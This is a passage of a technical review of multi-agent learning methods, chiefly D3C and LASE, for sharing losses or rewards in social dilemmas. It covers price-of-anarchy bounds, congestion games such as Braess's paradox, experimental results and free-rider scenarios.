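To find out how much agents should share, Gemp and colleagues aim to reduce the price of anarchy. Sharing doesn't change the total loss from any given set of strategies, or the lowest possible total, so it can lower the price of anarchy only by changing which strategies are equilibria. If everyone split all losses equally, all agents would minimise the same average, and the price of anarchy would be 1 as long as that average had a single local minimum. But a low total can still leave one agent with a large loss, and D3C is meant to find a compromise without starting from full sharing.

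### From the whole game to a single step

Computing the price of anarchy requires both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome of the whole game, which is usually infeasible. A learning agent sees only a small part of the game anyway. In gradient descent, each agent adjusts its strategy slightly in the direction that would lower its training loss fastest if the others stood still. When all agents do this at once, their joint strategy moves from x to x − Δt·F(x), where Δt is the step size and F(x) lists each agent's gradient with respect to its own strategy. Gemp and colleagues define a local price of anarchy on the line between these two points:

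ρ_x = [ max over equilibria x* on the line of Σ_i f_i^A(x*) ] ÷ [ min over points x′ on the line of Σ_i f_i^A(x′) ]

To find a bound on this ratio that agents could estimate, they used the theory of smooth games. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if every two outcomes s and s* satisfy

Σ_i C_i(s_i*, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s)

where C_i is player i's cost and C is the total cost. On the left, each player in turn switches to its part of s* while the others stay at s, and the sum adds up the costs to the players that switch. The inequality limits how much players can harm each other.

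Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No player gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the left side and therefore no larger than λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s). If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

C(s) / C(s*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ)

For example, when travel time on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work. The total travel time of selfish drivers is then at most 2.5 times what it would be under the best routing.

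The smoothness inequality has to hold for every pair of outcomes, including pairs that contain no equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues could therefore apply it to the joint strategies before and after a learning step, where agents can measure their losses. Their theorem assumes that all training losses are positive and that gradients don't change too abruptly. For a small enough step, and leaving out terms of order Δt²,

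ρ_x ≤ max_i { 1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log f_i^A + ‖∇_i f_i^A‖² / (μ̄·f_i^A) ) }

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term inside it is the proportional rate at which agent i's training loss grows while all the agents learn. The second depends on the size of the agent's own gradient and on a constant μ̄ that the designer chooses, and it disappears when μ̄ is very large. In that case, the bound is 1 plus the largest proportional increase in any agent's loss during the step, or just 1 if no agent's loss rises.

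The proof approximates each loss near the current strategies by its value and slope, which turns the smoothness inequality into a condition on measurable quantities. It then splits this condition into one per agent, with separate values λ_i and μ_i. If every agent meets its own condition, the group meets the joint one. For each agent, the smallest value of λ_i/(1 − μ_i) is roughly the larger of 1 and the agent's loss after the step divided by its loss before. The largest of these values across agents bounds the local price for the group.

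A shorter argument works when the step is very small. Each agent lowers its own training loss by taking its full step, so the only equilibrium on the line is at the end. If total loss is lower there than at the start, the local price is 1. If total loss is higher, the local price is the total after the step divided by the total before, which can't exceed the largest of the agents' individual ratios.

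In one of the appendix's games, learning can raise both agents' losses, and the bound can be exact. The losses are f₁ = x₁ − κx₂ and f₂ = x₂ − κx₁, with κ above 1. If κ is 2, both agents start at −10, and the step size is 0.1, each agent lowers its own x by 0.1. This reduces its loss by 0.1, but the other agent's step adds 0.2. Both losses rise from 10 to 10.1, so the local price of anarchy is 1.01, which equals the bound. Gemp and colleagues don't expect the bound to be this close in most games.

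A low local price of anarchy is only weak evidence about the game as a whole. Gemp and colleagues show that even two agents that already split all their losses equally can settle in the worse of two local optima.

### Keep the shares while losses fall

The bound contains the maximum of the agents' terms. Because these terms are non-negative, their maximum is never more than their sum, so each agent can reduce its own term, ρ_i, without a coordinator. Gemp and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from self-interest, equal to −ln A_ii times a coefficient ν.

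They also simplify ρ_i. The logarithm is there because the price of anarchy is a ratio, which doesn't work for negative losses. They drop it, as if they had defined the price as a difference, and replace the gradient term with a constant ε. Agent i then updates its row by

A_i ← A_i − η · ∇[ ReLU( d/dt f_i^A + ε ) − ν·ln A_ii ]

where η is a learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to agent i's own shares. If ε and ν are 0, the agent keeps its shares as long as its training loss isn't rising. When the loss rises, the agent changes its shares in the direction that slows the rise most.

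An agent's own shares can affect this trend because they change what its co-players learn. The linear game with κ = 2 shows this effect. The last two columns of the table below give the rates at which the agents' game losses change as both learn.

| Agent 1 gives | Agent 2 gives | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
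| 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Agent 1 gains by passing on its losses even if agent 2 passes on none, while agent 2's loss keeps rising, as with the lone giver and the recipient in the prisoner's dilemma. If agent 2 also follows the D3C rule, its rising loss makes it start passing on losses too. With ε = 0, both agents stop at 1/3, where their losses stop changing, although both would do better at 1/2. A positive ε moves them past 1/3, because each agent then keeps adjusting until its loss is falling at a rate of at least ε.

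Each agent adjusts its shares according to its training loss, which includes the losses other agents have passed to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, Gemp and colleagues tried having agents use their own game losses instead. This worked with two players but failed with three, five and ten.

They compare their rule to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy for repeated games in which a player repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, payoffs of 1 and 1.2 could count as good and payoffs of 0 and −0.2 as bad. If one of two such players then defects by accident, the other switches to defection in the next round, both get 0, and both return to cooperation. Against a partner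 that always defects, the player alternates between defecting and cooperating, and averages −0.1 a round. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player that defects once by accident keeps defecting from then on.

D3C applies the Win-Stay, Lose-Shift idea to trends in loss, so its agents behave differently when an outcome is bad but stable. A Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player that keeps getting 0 keeps switching, while a D3C agent with ε = 0 changes nothing because its loss isn't rising. Gemp and colleagues point out that the best outcome for the group is a resting point of their rule, since losses no longer change there. By the same reasoning, mutual defection is also a resting point once the agents have settled on it. To avoid getting stuck there, the agents have to start sharing on the way to the bad equilibrium or have a positive ε.

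When ε is positive, learning has converged, and the agents are hardly sharing yet, the formula implies that raising A_ij slightly changes the trend of agent i's training loss by about −(∂f_i/∂x_j)² per unit. Agent i therefore gives the largest shares of its loss to the co-players whose actions affect that loss most strongly, regardless of whether they have been cooperating or free-riding.

### Learning by trial

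The exact update requires each agent to differentiate through the losses of all the others. That is too expensive in large groups, and in reinforcement learning, agents usually have only scores to go on. The version for such games replaces the calculation with trial and error:

1. The agent starts with a weight of 0.99 on its own reward and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among its co-players. It can't start at exactly 1, because the update multiplies the existing weights and would never move a weight away from zero.
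2. It changes its row slightly in a random direction. Formally, it adds δ times a random vector of length 1 to the logarithms of its weights, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It holds these trial weights for a random number of training iterations, between 5 and 10 in Coins and Cleanup. Meanwhile, all agents keep training their policies on the mixed rewards.
4. It compares its average return in this trial, G, with the average from the previous trial, G_b, and computes ReLU((G_b − G)/τ + ε), where τ is the length of the trial.
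5. It moves its original weights away from the trial direction, in proportion to this number. With ε = 0, it leaves them alone if the return didn't fall. Then it starts a new trial.

Holding the weights fixed for several iterations gives co-players time to react, which is also necessary for agents that tune their own caring weight. But the comparison is noisy, because other agents are running their own trials at the same time and a policy that is getting better at the game also raises the return. Gemp and colleagues assume that the estimate stays accurate enough.

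Suppose one of two agents tries raising the share it gives from 1% to 1.15%, and over 8 iterations its average return falls from 10 to 6. With the settings Gemp and colleagues list for Coins and Cleanup (δ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and ε = 100), the agent then lowers its share from 1% to 0.870%. If its return had risen from 10 to 14 instead, it would still have lowered its share, to 0.871%. With ε = 0 and the other settings unchanged, the fall in return from 10 to 6 would lower the share only to about 0.999%.

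With ε this large, the agent moves away from nearly every direction it tries, slightly further when the result was bad. The directions are random, so most of this movement cancels out over many trials, while the slightly larger moves after bad results gradually shift the agent toward better shares. The rule can still work, but it is barely "win-stay". Chance also changes the shares a lot. Over 100 trials, it would typically change the ratio between two weights by a factor of about 2.7.

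The implementation also keeps the logarithm of each weight from falling below −5 (a weight of about 0.0067), so a D3C agent never entirely stops sharing with a co-player, however badly that co-player behaves. In a game with five players, each co-player's starting weight of 0.0025 is already below this limit, so the first update raises it. After that, an agent's weight on its own reward can't settle above about 97%.

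At every step, each agent broadcasts its reward to all the others. Each recipient also needs to know its share of that reward, unless the sender multiplies the reward by the share and sends only the result. The agents don't need to see each other's policies or gradients, which limits how much they have to communicate, and Gemp and colleagues suggest that sending rewards to only some co-players could reduce communication further. The algorithm doesn't check whether the reported rewards are true.

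### Giving away a loss

Sharing a positive loss makes the recipient worse off. Gemp and colleagues say that when an agent sets its row of the matrix, it is deciding whom to steal from, since giving another agent a loss amounts to taking reward away from it. When rewards are positive, as with apples in Cleanup, the same matrix makes the agent give reward away.

An agent learns the same behaviour whether the designer writes the game in losses or in rewards, because adding a constant to all of its losses leaves its gradients unchanged. But if the transfers count as income, this choice can greatly change how much an agent ends up with. In the prisoner's dilemma, when only A gives a share of 0.2, A defects and B cooperates. If the game is written in rewards, B ends up with 0.04. Suppose the designer instead writes each payoff as a loss of 2 minus the payoff, which leaves the moves and incentives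 the same. A's loss is then 0.8 and B's is 2.2. After A passes on a fifth of its loss, B's loss is 2.36, which is equivalent to a payoff of −0.36.

Gemp and colleagues also see the transfer as a trade. The agent that passes on its loss gets immediate relief, and the recipient gets information it can learn from about how its actions affect someone else. But they note that this isn't a market, because the agent that "steals" can always force the transaction. A market would need a stage where agents could negotiate or refuse.

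The researchers tried the reverse scheme, in which agents take on a share of others' losses. This is closer to what most people would call altruism, but it made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma and they dropped it. They think it could work in theory, if what an agent learns from another's loss reduces its own loss faster than the share it takes on adds to it.

The linear game suggests why agents may not start taking on each other's losses. When neither agent shares, agent 1's training loss rises at a rate of 1. If agent 1 passes on a tenth of its loss, the rate drops to 0.63. If it instead takes on a tenth of agent 2's loss, the rate rises to 1.07, and it has to take on more than a third before the rate falls below 1. An agent that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help would learn to pass on its own losses and stop taking on the other agent's.

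### Four criteria and one guarantee

Gemp and colleagues wanted their method to meet four criteria: efficiency (the best total outcome), budget balance, individual rationality (agents want to take part), and incentive compatibility (the resulting behaviour is a Nash equilibrium). They cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem as showing that no mechanism can meet all four perfectly, and aim to meet them approximately.

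The original theorem, from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), is narrower and covers one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, and each value could lie anywhere in a certain range. If the two ranges overlap and no outsider adds money, no rules can simultaneously make honesty an equilibrium, leave neither trader expecting to lose by taking part, and ensure that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more.

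If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the outsider would have to add at least 1/6 on average. Without that contribution, the best rules produce a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. Those rules still achieve about 84% of the possible gains, so meeting the criteria approximately comes fairly close to the ideal in this example.

The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances, selling at a price of 2 whenever both agree satisfies every condition. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) points out that the conflict also disappears if an outsider fixes the price and efficiency covers only trades that both sides would accept at that price. The conflict returns when there are several units or several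 kinds of goods.

The theorem doesn't rule out meeting all four criteria in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where everyone knows the payoffs. If transfers count as income and both agents give just over 1/7, both cooperate and earn 1 instead of 0, and neither can gain by giving noticeably less. This would be harder if payoffs were private, since an agent might profit from misreporting its rewards. D3C avoids the problem by assuming the broadcasts are honest.

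Gemp and colleagues guarantee only one of the four criteria, budget balance. For efficiency, they rely on the agents reducing a simplified form of an upper bound on the local price of anarchy.

Gemp and colleagues offer three arguments for individual rationality. Agents start out almost entirely self-interested, a penalty discourages them from moving away from that, and in experiments sharing usually improved each agent's own results. The penalty can't have contributed much, because the main text sets its coefficient ν to zero in every game except Coins, where it is 0.00001, while the appendix gives 0.000001 for the grid-world games. They also argue that an agent that can reduce its loss by itself never shifts its weights. This holds when ε is 0, but not at the value of 100 they list for Coins and Cleanup.

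The D3C paper proves a result about incentive compatibility under conditions it calls narrow. Strategies must be unrestricted, and each agent's loss must be convex, with each variable's own curvature outweighing its interactions with all the others. Learning then leads to a single stable point, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game with mixed losses. An agent that cared only about its original loss might therefore still gain by deviating. The proof also holds the shares fixed, so it doesn't show whether an agent could do better by giving less.

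## What D3C achieved, and what happens when some agents stay selfish

The theory behind D3C guarantees little beyond budget balance, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. In every experiment, Gemp and colleagues gave D3C either to all the agents or to none. The results therefore show whether agents that share rewards learn to cooperate with each other, but not how they cope with free-riders.

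### Four drivers and a shortcut

Four drivers commute between the same two places. The upper route starts with a road that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and ends with a road that always takes 45 minutes. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. With two drivers on each route, every trip takes 65 minutes.

A new link then joins the two crowded roads, creating a shortcut that avoids both 45-minute roads. A crowded road takes at most 40 minutes, so each driver is faster on the shortcut whatever the others do. But when all four use it, every trip takes 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everybody slower.

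Selfish drivers that learned by gradient descent ended up with travel times of 80 minutes, compared with an optimum of 65, for a price of anarchy of 80/65, or 1.23. Over 1,000 runs, D3C drivers came close to the best possible total on average. Without the link, there was no dilemma, and selfish and D3C drivers did about equally well, so sharing did no harm in that case.

The network is small enough to work out how much sharing this takes. Suppose each driver gives away a share w of its travel time, split equally among the other three. With all four on the shortcut, a driver that moves to the upper route travels 5 minutes longer and saves each of the others 10 minutes. It moves if 5(1 − w) is less than 10w, so w has to exceed 1/3. Once two drivers have left, one for each of the old routes, trips average 67.5 minutes. A driver that leaves now travels 15 minutes longer and saves only two of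 the others 10 minutes each, so the remaining two stay on the shortcut until w exceeds 9/13, or about 0.69. At w = 0.75, all four drivers share the total travel time equally. Moderate shares bring most of the improvement and put the group within 4% of the best total.

Gemp and colleagues also generated 1,000 random networks with the same layout, and D3C drivers again had shorter commutes on average than selfish ones. They designed every network to exhibit the paradox, so the result doesn't show how much sharing would help on ordinary roads.

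In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) later gave D3C drivers other goals on the original network. Drivers that adjusted their shares to reduce both total travel time and inequality had shorter commutes than drivers that aimed only to reduce total travel time. So the original D3C apparently doesn't always find the best routes, even on this network.

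### A prisoner's dilemma for ten

In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses how much to cooperate with every other player separately. If x_jk is how much player j cooperates with player k, player i's loss is

f_i = Σ_j (1 − x_ji)² + (the sum of x_jk² over all pairs in which k is not i)

Player i wants everybody to cooperate with it and nobody to cooperate with anyone else. Selfish players set every x to 0 and lose 9 each. The group does best when every x is 1/10, which reduces each player's loss to 8.1. D3C players reached this optimum with almost no variation over 1,000 runs.

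However, selfish play raises the total loss in this game only about 11% above the optimum, since the price of anarchy is 9/8.1, or 10/9. Gemp and colleagues write that the price of anarchy grows without limit if a small number c replaces the 1 in the formula, and they label a run with c = 1/9 as having a price of anarchy of 10. This seems to be a mistake, because changing c multiplies the losses at both the equilibrium and the optimum by c², which leaves the ratio at 10/9. D3C also solved the two-player version, which is a harder test because its price of anarchy is 2.

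The variant in which agents adjust their shares to lower their own game losses failed here with more than two players. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that agents give away too much. If two agents each choose their share to minimise their own game loss in the long run, both settle on 1/2, which is also best for the pair. With three or more players, each would like to send half of its loss to every co-player. This would take the whole loss with three players and more than the whole with a larger group, so in either case agents would give everything away. Three players would then cooperate at a level of 1/2 instead of 1/3 and lose 4.5 in total instead of 4. With ten players, giving everything away would raise the total only from 81 to 81.1, so this can't fully explain the failure.

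### Learning from scores

The remaining experiments use the trial-and-error version of D3C.

In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table with six positions, moving toward the nearer one and stopping once it is adjacent. Prey receive a reward of −1 for each step spent next to the predator and −0.01 for each attempt to move. The prey under attack can escape only if the other moves out of the way at the same time, but the other has no selfish reason to accept the 0.01 penalty. Over 1,000 runs, D3C agents came close to the highest possible total return, and each learned to put weight on the other's reward. Training put each prey in danger equally often, which made this easier because an agent that helped its partner in one episode could benefit in the next.

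In Coins, D3C agents earned nearly as much, averaged over ten training runs, as agents trained directly to maximise the total return. But in one run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, the agents learned to cooperate, lapsed into taking each other's coins and then learned to cooperate again. During the lapse, both agents shifted weight back toward their own reward. Similar swings occurred under various settings of the algorithm.

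Gemp and colleagues tested whether the agents' weights moved together by correlating the step-by-step changes in one agent's weights with those in its partner's. The correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.34, and a comparison with reshuffled pairs gave p = 0.018. They take this as a sign of reciprocity, but the evidence is weak, because the same pattern would appear if something else made both agents' returns fall at once and each responded only to its own return. Still, it is encouraging that cooperation recovered from the lapse even though both agents had become less generous.

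An average over a whole run can hide such lapses. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) proposed a measure called the "price of learning" for commuters that learn by trial and error. It would reveal the lapses because it compares the group's expected cost with the lowest possible cost at each moment of training.

In five-player Cleanup, D3C raised both the group's return and individual returns above those of selfish A2C agents. Agents trained to maximise the group's return always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned and got nothing. D3C agents took turns eating and cleaning, and all earned something.

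Fully prosocial agents divide the work just as unevenly in more recent experiments. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the most productive group of five consisted of agents that added the others' average outcome to their own objective. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing in the whole run. Agents penalized for being ahead of or behind the others each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but the group collected about 12% fewer apples. (These agents estimated each other's rewards instead of observing them, and also considered expected future rewards.) D3C agents have no penalty for inequality. They may take turns because each keeps more than an equal share of its own reward, so cleaning all the time is less attractive to them than to agents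 that count everyone's apples equally.

The Cleanup result may also be fragile. When Kwon and colleagues trained seven D3C agents to raise total reward, the group harvested poorly. With equality added to the goal, the group harvested as much as fully prosocial agents, with the work divided much more evenly. They ran only three seeds per condition and used a different base algorithm, so it's hard to tell whether the two extra players caused the poor harvest.

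In a simplified version of Cleanup, D3C came close to the best possible return, but selfish A2C agents also did well, so the game isn't much of a test.

D3C improved on selfish agents most slowly in HarvestPatch, where apples grow in patches and agents have to avoid stripping a patch bare, possibly because a harvest game requires agents to hold back. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of benchmark games for learning agents, includes a related game with an open field, in which agents did well only when they all received a common reward. In two other versions, where it is easier to keep others away from the apples, a reward exchange ratio of 0.75 was enough. An agent that starts with 99% of the weight on its own reward has to change its weights a great deal before it shares everything.

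### When sharing isn't enough

Agents can fail to reach the best outcome even if they share everything equally. In one of Gemp and colleagues' examples, each of two agents chooses between two actions. Their total loss is −1 for one mismatched pair of actions, −0.75 for the other mismatched pair and 0 if they choose the same action. Once they settle on −0.75, neither agent can improve the total alone, because switching would raise it to 0. According to the paper, the chance of ending up there from a random start is 3/7. D3C can't help, because it changes which losses the agents minimize, and these two already minimize the same one.

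*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) makes the related criticism that even when the price of anarchy is 1, there can be several equally good equilibria, and the agents may fail to agree on one. It also points out that D3C fell short of fully cooperative agents in the more complex games.

In another example, agent 1 loses x₁² and agent 2 loses x₂² − 1.1x₁². Selfish agents choose 0 and lose nothing. The total loss can fall without limit as x₁ grows, but agent 1's loss grows too. D3C agents stop when agent 1 has lost 1.08 and agent 2 has gained 1.16. Gemp and colleagues present stopping there as a virtue, since agents that only minimised the total would create unlimited inequality. However, agent 1 ends up worse off than if it had stayed selfish, unless transfers count as income. If they do, it roughly breaks even, because agent 2 passes on part of its gain.

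### Three defectors among ten

Gemp and colleagues address selfish agents only in a proof about the prisoner's dilemma described above. According to the proof, when some players run D3C and the rest are selfish, the D3C players end up with strictly lower losses. The main text refers to experiments in which only some agents use D3C, but the cited appendix contains only this proof.

Suppose three of the ten players defect against everybody. The other seven set their cooperation with the defectors to 0 and play a seven-player version of the game among themselves, in which each cooperates with the other six at a level of 1/7. Each of the seven loses 3 because the defectors don't cooperate with it, plus 36/7 within its own group, or about 8.14 in total. Each defector loses 9 because nobody cooperates with it, plus 6/7 because the seven cooperate with each other, or about 9.86 in total. If all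 ten defected, each would lose 9.

More generally, if k of the n players share, each sharer's loss is lower than under universal defection by (k − 1)/k, and each defector's loss is higher by the same amount. Two sharers are enough for both to benefit. A defector also has good reason to join, since when seven players already share, becoming the eighth would cut its loss from 9.86 to about 8.13.

The results in this game are favourable on both of the report's questions. The sharers give free-riders nothing and continue to cooperate with each other. They can do this because cooperation is excludable, meaning agents can choose whom to cooperate with. D3C also selects these partners automatically, because an agent cooperates with a co-player when it receives part of that co-player's loss, and selfish agents pass on none of theirs.

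In a small election simulation, D3C agents learned to share selectively. Two parties with two candidates each compete for one office, and candidates from the same party hurt their own chances by attacking each other. After 1,000 training steps, each candidate put a weight of about 0.46 each on itself and its party colleague, and about 0.04 on each opponent.

The proposition has two weaknesses. The proof assumes that the seven sharers reach their joint optimum. This is plausible given how reliably D3C solved the game when everyone used it, but Gemp and colleagues didn't test the assumption with defectors present. The game is also unusual because outsiders do worse when others cooperate, whereas in most social dilemmas they are unaffected or benefit.

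A more cunning agent could get around the exclusion by sending its losses to others while ignoring the losses it receives. D3C agents can't refuse a loss, so they would learn to reduce that agent's loss along with everyone else's. Suppose all ten players send a tenth of their losses to each player, including themselves, but three ignore what they receive and defect. The other seven then cooperate with everyone, including the defectors, at a level of 1/10.

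| What the other three do | Loss of each of the seven | Loss of each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Share and cooperate | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Keep their losses and defect | 8.14 | 9.86 |
| Pass on their losses and defect | 8.43 | 8.23 |

The exporters do better than the agents they exploit. An exporter also has no incentive to start cooperating, since its loss would rise from 8.23 to 8.32. The seven sharers can stop sending their own losses to the exporters, but this has no effect on agents that ignore those losses. Gemp and colleagues didn't test this kind of agent. To stop the exploitation, the sharers would need a way to refuse losses from agents that don't respond to theirs.

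### When free-riders can't be left out

In the road network, cooperation isn't excludable, because a driver that leaves the shortcut makes room for everyone still on it, whether or not they share their reward. Suppose selfish drivers always take the shortcut, while the sharers choose the routes that minimise their own combined travel time. The proof uses the same assumption for the prisoner's dilemma.

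| Selfish drivers | Average trip of the sharers | Trip of each selfish driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | – |
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | – | 80 |

With two selfish drivers, the two sharers take one old route each. They still gain from sharing, because they would need 80 minutes without it, but the selfish drivers gain four times as much. In a group of four sharers, a driver can cut its trip from 65 to 60 minutes by turning selfish. A second driver that does the same can expect to go from an average of 70 minutes to 60. A third would go from 75 to 80, so the defections should stop at two. Two of the four drivers still cooperate, and the group keeps most of the improvement.

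Cleanup is more like the road network than the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that cleans the river can't limit the benefit to its partners. Sharing agents may still find it worthwhile to clean for each other's sake, but selfish agents nearby will eat the apples too, and they have more time to do so because they don't clean. Withdrawing generosity from a free-rider would mean cleaning less, which would hurt everyone. Gemp and colleagues didn't put selfish agents into a D3C group in Cleanup either, so it's unclear whether the sharers would keep cleaning.

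Simulations with other kinds of agents suggest that free-riders would do well. In *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (2018), a population's total reward rose as more agents shared, but those that didn't share earned more individually than those that did.

Even when agents can exclude others, they have to know whom to exclude. *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (2020) simulated agents that make exchanges in pairs, so each could refuse a selfish partner. Half of the population started out social and half selfish, and agents could learn to switch. When agents kept no record of past favours, the social ones accepted any exchange that didn't hurt them, and the selfish ones took advantage. Neither type died out, but with half of the agents learning each day and more than 150 exchanges, the population began to shift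 toward selfishness. D3C agents have a separate weight for each co-player, which could serve as a kind of record. But each random trial changes all of an agent's weights at once, so the agent can't tell from a fall in its return which co-player was responsible.

Kwon and colleagues came closest to testing D3C against free-riders. They trained agents in seven-player Cleanup, then placed them with unfamiliar bots in several scenarios. The bots were free-riders in one scenario, and in others they were altruistic, took turns or reciprocated. Agents trained for both total reward and equality had the highest average score across the scenarios, ahead of agents trained in the test scenarios, though those agents may not have trained for long enough. Kwon and colleagues suspect that turn-taking made the agents more adaptable.

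The average combines free-riding bots with much friendlier ones, so it is a poor measure of how well the agents resist exploitation. The trained agents also didn't learn during the tests. D3C shares affect behaviour only through learning, so the agents couldn't have responded to free-riders by sharing less with them. The scenarios measure whether behaviour learned among agents that share rewards also works with unfamiliar agents. Testing whether D3C agents learn to share less with selfish agents would require selfish learners in the group while the shares are still changing.

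### Why altruism can make traffic worse

Drivers who care more about each other do not always reduce congestion, despite D3C's success in the traffic network. In congestion games, agents choose roads or other resources that become slower with use. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* that when delays in these games rise linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy can reach 2.5 for selfish agents but 3 for altruists, who minimise everyone's total delay.

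An example with two drivers shows how. Each has a direct road that takes 1 minute per driver on it. Each can also take a detour, which consists of the other driver's direct road followed by a private road that takes 2 minutes. Each trip takes 1 minute if both drivers take their direct roads and 3 minutes if both take detours. When both are on detours, a selfish driver would switch to its direct road, because that would cut its trip from 3 minutes to 2, even with the other driver on the same road. But the switch would delay the other driver by 1 minute, so the total travel time would stay at 6 minutes. An altruist who cares about the total therefore has no reason to switch, and two altruists can remain stuck at three times the best total.

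The altruists want the same thing but decide one at a time, as in the game where two fully sharing agents settle for −0.75. If both switched together, the total would fall from 6 to 2. Ferguson and colleagues show that the guarantee improves as larger groups of altruists can choose jointly. When agents decide alone, even the best-designed individual objectives can lower the worst case only to about 2.01.

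This fits D3C's traffic result because the Braess network has no such trap. As drivers leave the shortcut one by one, alternating between the two old routes, the total falls from 320 minutes to 295, 270, 265 and then 260. If all four drivers share equally and each picks a single route, the only equilibrium total is 260 minutes. The random networks had the same layout, so they don't show how D3C would perform on networks where altruists can get stuck.

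D3C also has some protection that full altruism lacks. In the two-driver example, each driver would leave the detour as long as both gave away less than half of their travel time. Agents that start out almost selfish and share only as much as they need would therefore avoid getting stuck on the detour.

In some networks, altruism reliably helps. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers games in which each player uses a single resource and delays rise linearly. If a fraction α of the players are altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), which falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1 when everyone is altruistic. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a similar finding that the price of anarchy falls as drivers become more altruistic in traffic of infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible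 effect on congestion.

That doesn't necessarily hold when only some of the traffic is altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied mixtures of altruistic and selfish traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars among human commuters. The networks were series-parallel, made up of roads joined end to end or side by side. In the worst case, a mixture increased congestion the most, compared with everyone being selfish, when exactly half of the traffic was altruistic. This potential harm disappeared as the altruistic fraction approached 0 or 1. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, worked out conditions under which altruists in such networks are guaranteed to help.

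The Braess network isn't series-parallel, because the new link runs between the two routes, so these results don't directly apply to it. In the four-driver example, adding sharers never makes the group slower. Total travel time is 320 minutes with no sharers or one, 270 with two or three, and 260 with four. A lone sharer makes no difference because no other driver passes it any travel time, so it stays on the shortcut. A lone altruist would leave the shortcut and take 85 minutes so that the three selfish drivers could each take 70.

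## How LASE sets its gifts by a model of empathy

Unlike D3C agents, agents that use LASE ("Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy") judge each co-player separately. At every step, a LASE agent estimates how much better each co-player's action was for it than the action it expected from that co-player. The bigger the difference, the larger the share of its reward it gives that co-player. Kong and colleagues, who designed LASE, present this as a computational model of empathy, and cite a 2006 study by Singer and colleagues which found that people's empathic responses to others depend on how fair those others seem.

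A LASE agent trains its policy on the reward it has left after giving gifts to its co-players, plus the gifts it receives. Despite the name, it doesn't care about its co-players in the first section's sense, because it puts no weight on how they fare. Unlike D3C agents, which adjust their generosity to reach a goal, a LASE agent sets every gift by a fixed formula and learns only the predictions that go into the formula.

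### The formula

Agent i gives co-player j the fraction

w_ij = [ Q_i(o_i, a) − Σ_a′ π_i(a′ | ô_j) · Q_i(o_i, (a_−j, a′)) ] ÷ M

M = (N − 1) · [ max_a′ Q_i(o_i, (a_−j, a′)) − min_a′ Q_i(o_i, (a_−j, a′)) ]

Here Q_i(o_i, a) is the future reward that agent i expects from the game when it observes o_i and the agents take the actions a. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which averages agent i's expected reward over every action a′ that j could have taken, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The average is weighted by the probabilities π_i that agent i assigned to j's actions. N is the number of agents.

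For example, suppose four agents play a game like Cleanup, and agent i expects a future reward of 10 if j cleans and 4 if j does nothing. (These numbers are made up.) If agent i estimates a 0.25 probability that j will clean, the baseline is 5.5. When j does clean, agent i gives j (10 − 5.5)/(3 × 6), or a quarter, of its reward at that step. If agent i had estimated the probability at 0.9, the baseline would be 9.4 and agent i would give j only about 3% of its reward.

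The largest possible share is 1/(N − 1), which is a third in a group of four. A co-player receives this share if it takes the best action for agent i when agent i was certain it would take the worst. Kong and colleagues compare this to the special happiness people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. With this cap, the N − 1 gifts never add up to more than the agent's reward. The agent keeps the rest, so budget balance holds.

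If j's action was worse than expected, the formula gives a negative number, which would mean that agent i takes reward from j. Kong and colleagues consider this case too intricate, particularly when j is uncooperative, and set the share to zero. LASE agents are generous on average only because of this cut-off. Without it, an agent with accurate predictions would have an average share of exactly zero, because its good and bad surprises would cancel out.

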